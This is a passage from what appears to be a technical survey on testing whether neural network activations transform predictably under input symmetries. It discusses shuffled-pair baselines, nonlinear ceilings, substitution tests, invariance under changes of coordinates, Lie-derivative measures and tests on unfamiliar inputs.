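A related score uses the whole group at once. If the matrices are right, $\rho(g)^{-1}\psi(gx)$ is the same vector for every $g$, so the variance of these vectors measures the error. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, apply this idea to the outputs of molecular networks, where the correct rotation of the output is known. They rotate a molecule, run the network, rotate the output back, and repeat with other rotations. For a squared-error loss, the total loss equals the loss of the averaged output plus the variance around that average, so they can state the variance as a percentage of the loss.

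In three networks trained on randomly rotated molecules, this share generally fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, but a protein-generating network still reached about 6% at one noise level after a million steps. For a hidden layer, learned matrices would replace the known rotations. If a learned matrix has eigenvalues near zero, its inverse magnifies small errors.

### Shuffled pairs

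The next check repeats the procedure after pairing each original with the transformed copy of a different input. On held-out pairs, $R^2$ should be about zero or slightly negative. A clearly positive score means something other than the correct pairing produces the fit, such as near-duplicate inputs in both the training and held-out sets.

Testing on random pairs can also expose a badly defined score. Suppose both sets of activations have a mean of length 10 and a total variance of 1, and the score is the fraction of squared length explained, without subtracting the mean. A matrix that sends one mean to the other then scores about 0.99 on random pairs. For vectors read at each position of an image, shuffling the images but keeping the positions shows how much of the score comes from position alone.

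Shuffled pairs are a weak baseline for a nearly invariant layer. In the two-number example, the identity scores 0.960, so beating the shuffled fit is little evidence that a matrix has captured the change.

### A nonlinear map as a ceiling

When a matrix explains only part of the change, the network may have lost the information, or the change may be predictable but nonlinear. Training a flexible nonlinear map on the same pairs helps distinguish these two cases.

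*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies a layer much like the four edge neurons. If the bright side of an edge faces an angle $\theta$, the neurons output the positive parts of $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $-\cos\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$. A quarter turn shifts the four values cyclically, so a matrix can map each edge's activation to that of the turned edge. No matrix can do this for a 45-degree turn. The edges at 0 and 90 degrees have activations $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, and after the turn these become $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.71, 0.71, 0)$, which fixes the first two columns of the matrix. An edge at 45 degrees has the activation $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$, which the matrix would map to $(0.5, 1, 0.5, 0)$, but the turned edge's actual activation is $(0, 1, 0, 0)$.

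If all angles are equally likely, the best matrix with a constant term has an $R^2$ of about 0.85, but it explains none of the variance along the direction $a_1 - a_2 + a_3 - a_4$. A nonlinear map can be exact if it subtracts opposite neurons to recover $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, rotates them, and takes the positive parts again.

The nonlinear score is only a rough ceiling, because a larger map or more data might do better. Schlesinger and colleagues avoid training a map by computing mutual information, which is maximal when the activations before and after a transformation determine each other. In their example with squared features, where the linear fit was poor, mutual information correctly showed a perfect relation. This works only when activations take few distinct values. If nearly every activation is unique, any pairing looks like a perfect relation. The score for shuffled pairs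 rose for this reason when the researchers kept 16 bits per image instead of 4.

For real layers they use *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the inner products among the original activations with those among the transformed ones. CKA needs no fitted map. It was 0.74 for the squared features and 0.007 for a filter that is not equivariant to the quarter turn. But exact equivariance guarantees a CKA of 1 only if the transformation acts by an orthogonal matrix. Otherwise, the inner products can change. In Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's layer, the inner product for two edges 90 degrees apart varies between 0 and 0.5 as both edges turn together.

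### Putting the prediction into the network

A matrix can pass all these checks and still miss a small direction on which later layers depend. The remedy is to replace the activation of $x$ with $\rho(g)\psi(x)$, run the rest of the network $h$, and compare the result with the output for the transformed image:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(\rho(g)\psi(x)) - h(\psi(gx))\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(\psi(x)) - h(\psi(gx))\|^2}.$$

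The score is 1 for a perfect substitution and 0 for one that does no better than leaving the activation unchanged. If the denominator is tiny, the output hardly depends on the transformation and the test has no power. One can then instead compare activations at a later layer that does change.

The target should be the network's output for the transformed image. Lenc and Vedaldi instead trained their maps on the correct label. Freezing $\rho(g)$ after fitting it to activations prevents it from adapting to the output.

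A second control adds random errors of the same size as the matrix's errors to the true activation $\psi(gx)$. If the matrix disturbs the output more than the random errors do, its errors are concentrated where later layers are sensitive. The replacement must also cover every path to the output, because in a network with skip connections, replacing the output of one block leaves the original information on the path around it.

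*Stitching* experiments, which connect two different networks, show how much the choice of map matters. Godfrey and colleagues fed activations from the early layers of one small image classifier through a trainable map into the later layers of another. When the map could only permute neurons and rescale them by positive factors, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. An unrestricted linear map did even better. Success with a flexible map trained on the output is therefore weak evidence that two sets of activations match.

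### What survives a change of coordinates

Changing the activation coordinates by $a \mapsto Aa$ turns the transformation matrix $\rho(g)$ into $A\rho(g)A^{-1}$. As with the doubled edge neuron earlier, the new matrix has the same eigenvalues and trace and satisfies the same relations, but it may no longer be orthogonal. Scores can also change. Multiplying the small coordinate $v$ in the earlier example by 10 lowers the identity's overall $R^2$ from 0.960 to −1, while the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}E$ remain 0 and 4.

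| Property | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalues, traces, relations, number of each irreducible part | Any invertible matrix |
| Eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}E$ | Any invertible matrix |
| Overall $R^2$, orthogonality, angles between directions | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| Squared error | Rotations and reflections |
| Number of non-zero entries in each row, up to order | Renumbering and rescaling neurons |

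Yao and colleagues propose that every claim about activations specify four things: which changes of coordinates only redescribe the activations, what kind of object the claim is about and how it transforms, which procedure computes the object, and what property the object is supposed to have. For a quarter turn, the object might be a $d \times d$ matrix that transforms as above, the procedure might be least squares, and the property might be that all the matrix's eigenvalues are fourth roots of unity.

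The fitting procedure must give the same object, suitably transformed, in any permitted coordinates, and the property being reported must not depend on the coordinates. Ordinary least squares meets the first condition for every invertible change of coordinates $A$. Ridge regression meets it only for rotations and reflections, because its penalty depends on lengths. A matrix's eigenvalues stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates, but if the matrix is refitted by ridge regression in the new coordinates, they are guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations and reflections.

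#### The limit set by the architecture

Permitting fewer changes of coordinates can make any claim valid, but the architecture determines the minimum set that must be permitted. If some change of weights multiplies the activations by $A$ without affecting the network's function, then $A$ must be a permitted change of coordinates. Otherwise the claim is about one choice of weights rather than the function they compute.

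The activation function determines much of this limit. Godfrey and colleagues define its *intertwiner group* as the invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Aa) = B\,\sigma(a) \quad\text{for every } a.$$

The next layer's weights can then absorb $B^{-1}$. For a sigmoid, only permutations qualify. ReLU also allows positive rescaling of each neuron, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(ca) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ for $c > 0$. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies.

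Renumbering neurons after a sigmoid leaves an orthogonal matrix orthogonal, but after a ReLU one can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, which may destroy orthogonality without changing any output. *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) removes this freedom to rescale when comparing networks by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Doing the same before fitting makes $R^2$ and orthogonality independent of the neurons' scales.

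The limit also depends on where in a network one reads the activations. In a transformer's attention layer, each position has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, which affect the result only through products $q^\top k$. Multiplying all queries by an invertible $\Lambda$ and all keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves every product unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles and lengths among keys are not properties of the network's function. Changing the weights in this way doesn't alter the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject angles there. Many language models also use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys within a set of planes by amounts that depend on position. $\Lambda$ can then only rotate and scale each plane separately, which is still enough to change angles.

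Someone testing a matrix on keys can use a distance that Yao and colleagues construct for another purpose. For a true key $k$ and a predicted key $\hat k$, it is

$$(k - \hat k)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[qq^\top]\,(k - \hat k),$$

the mean squared change in the attention score when $\hat k$ replaces $k$. The factors of $\Lambda$ cancel. The distance also weights errors by their effect on attention, so it resembles a small substitution test.

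Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained network's angles describe only that network, with its particular weights. But they reply that anyone who wants to generalize must show that the angles are stable across training runs.

Nobody has a complete list of the weight changes that preserve a network's function. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) search for such changes automatically, including in pretrained transformers, and allow them to depend on the data. In one family, a layer has more hidden units than the batch has inputs. One unit changes, and the output weights of several others compensate, so the outputs on that batch stay the same. Two networks can therefore agree on every output in a small batch while their activations differ, so a substitution test needs many inputs. Outputs on other inputs can differ,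 so this family doesn't raise the limit for claims about the whole function.

### Measuring very small transformations

For a continuous group, one can also test the transformation at its starting point. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, transform the input by a small amount $t$, undo the expected change in the output, and differentiate at $t = 0$. If the expected change is $\exp(tL)$, this gives

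$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\exp(-tL)\,\psi(g_tx) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\psi(g_tx) - L\psi(x).$$

Their *local equivariance error* is the average squared length of this vector, divided by the number of outputs. It is zero for every input if $\exp(tL)$ predicts the activations exactly. Automatic differentiation computes it without a step size, and the chain rule splits it into contributions from each layer.

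Across 410 image classifiers, more accurate networks had lower equivariance error for small shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers, even though convolutional networks are designed around shifts. Much of the error in convolutional networks came from nonlinearities and from layers that reduce the resolution. Both can produce *aliasing*, in which detail too fine for the grid shows up as a false coarse pattern that moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts.

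Gruver and colleagues assumed that the output either stays the same or moves like an image, rather than learning $L$. Schlesinger and colleagues applied the measure under this assumption to networks built to be exactly equivariant, and it failed to detect the equivariance of any of them. In such networks, a rotation can also mix the channels. Using a learned $L$ would address this, but the measure would still be unsuitable for a network that is equivariant to quarter turns but not to the rotations in between.

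### Inputs unlike the training data

Held-out inputs usually come from the same data set as the training inputs, but the claim about $\rho(g)$ covers every input. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) tested how far learned invariance extends. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits in four rotations. One version had invariance built in, another learned it only from the rotated images, and a third learned it from the rotated images and a penalty on changes in its raw outputs.

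| Source of invariance | Accuracy | Change in raw outputs | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotated images only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotated images and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The network trained only on rotated images classified them almost as well as the invariant one, but saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, showed that it relied on different pixels in different orientations. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, even slight blending sharply reduced this network's invariance, while the other two networks remained close to invariant. However, the penalty also made the network trained with it less sensitive to all changes in the input, not just rotations. An identity matrix would predict such a network's outputs well simply because they change little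 when the input changes.

Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, found more robust invariance in a similar experiment. They trained two-layer nonlinear networks on transformed digits with a squared-error loss and tested them on random noise. The typical error rose little, and it was smaller in networks with fewer hidden units and in those trained on more images. Both experiments used small networks, but they differed in depth, loss and measure of invariance, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

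Evidence from larger networks is closer to the first result. Gruver and colleagues found that pretrained classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar gaps.

A matrix fitted to photographs should also be tested on a different kind of image. If it fails, refitting on the new images helps locate the problem. If a different matrix fits them well, each kind of image has its own rule, unless a single matrix can fit both. That may be possible when the two matrices disagree only in directions that one data set never reaches, and fitting both kinds of image together would show whether it is. If the new fit also fails, and a nonlinear map does no better, the network probably doesn't respond to the transformation in a regular way on those images.
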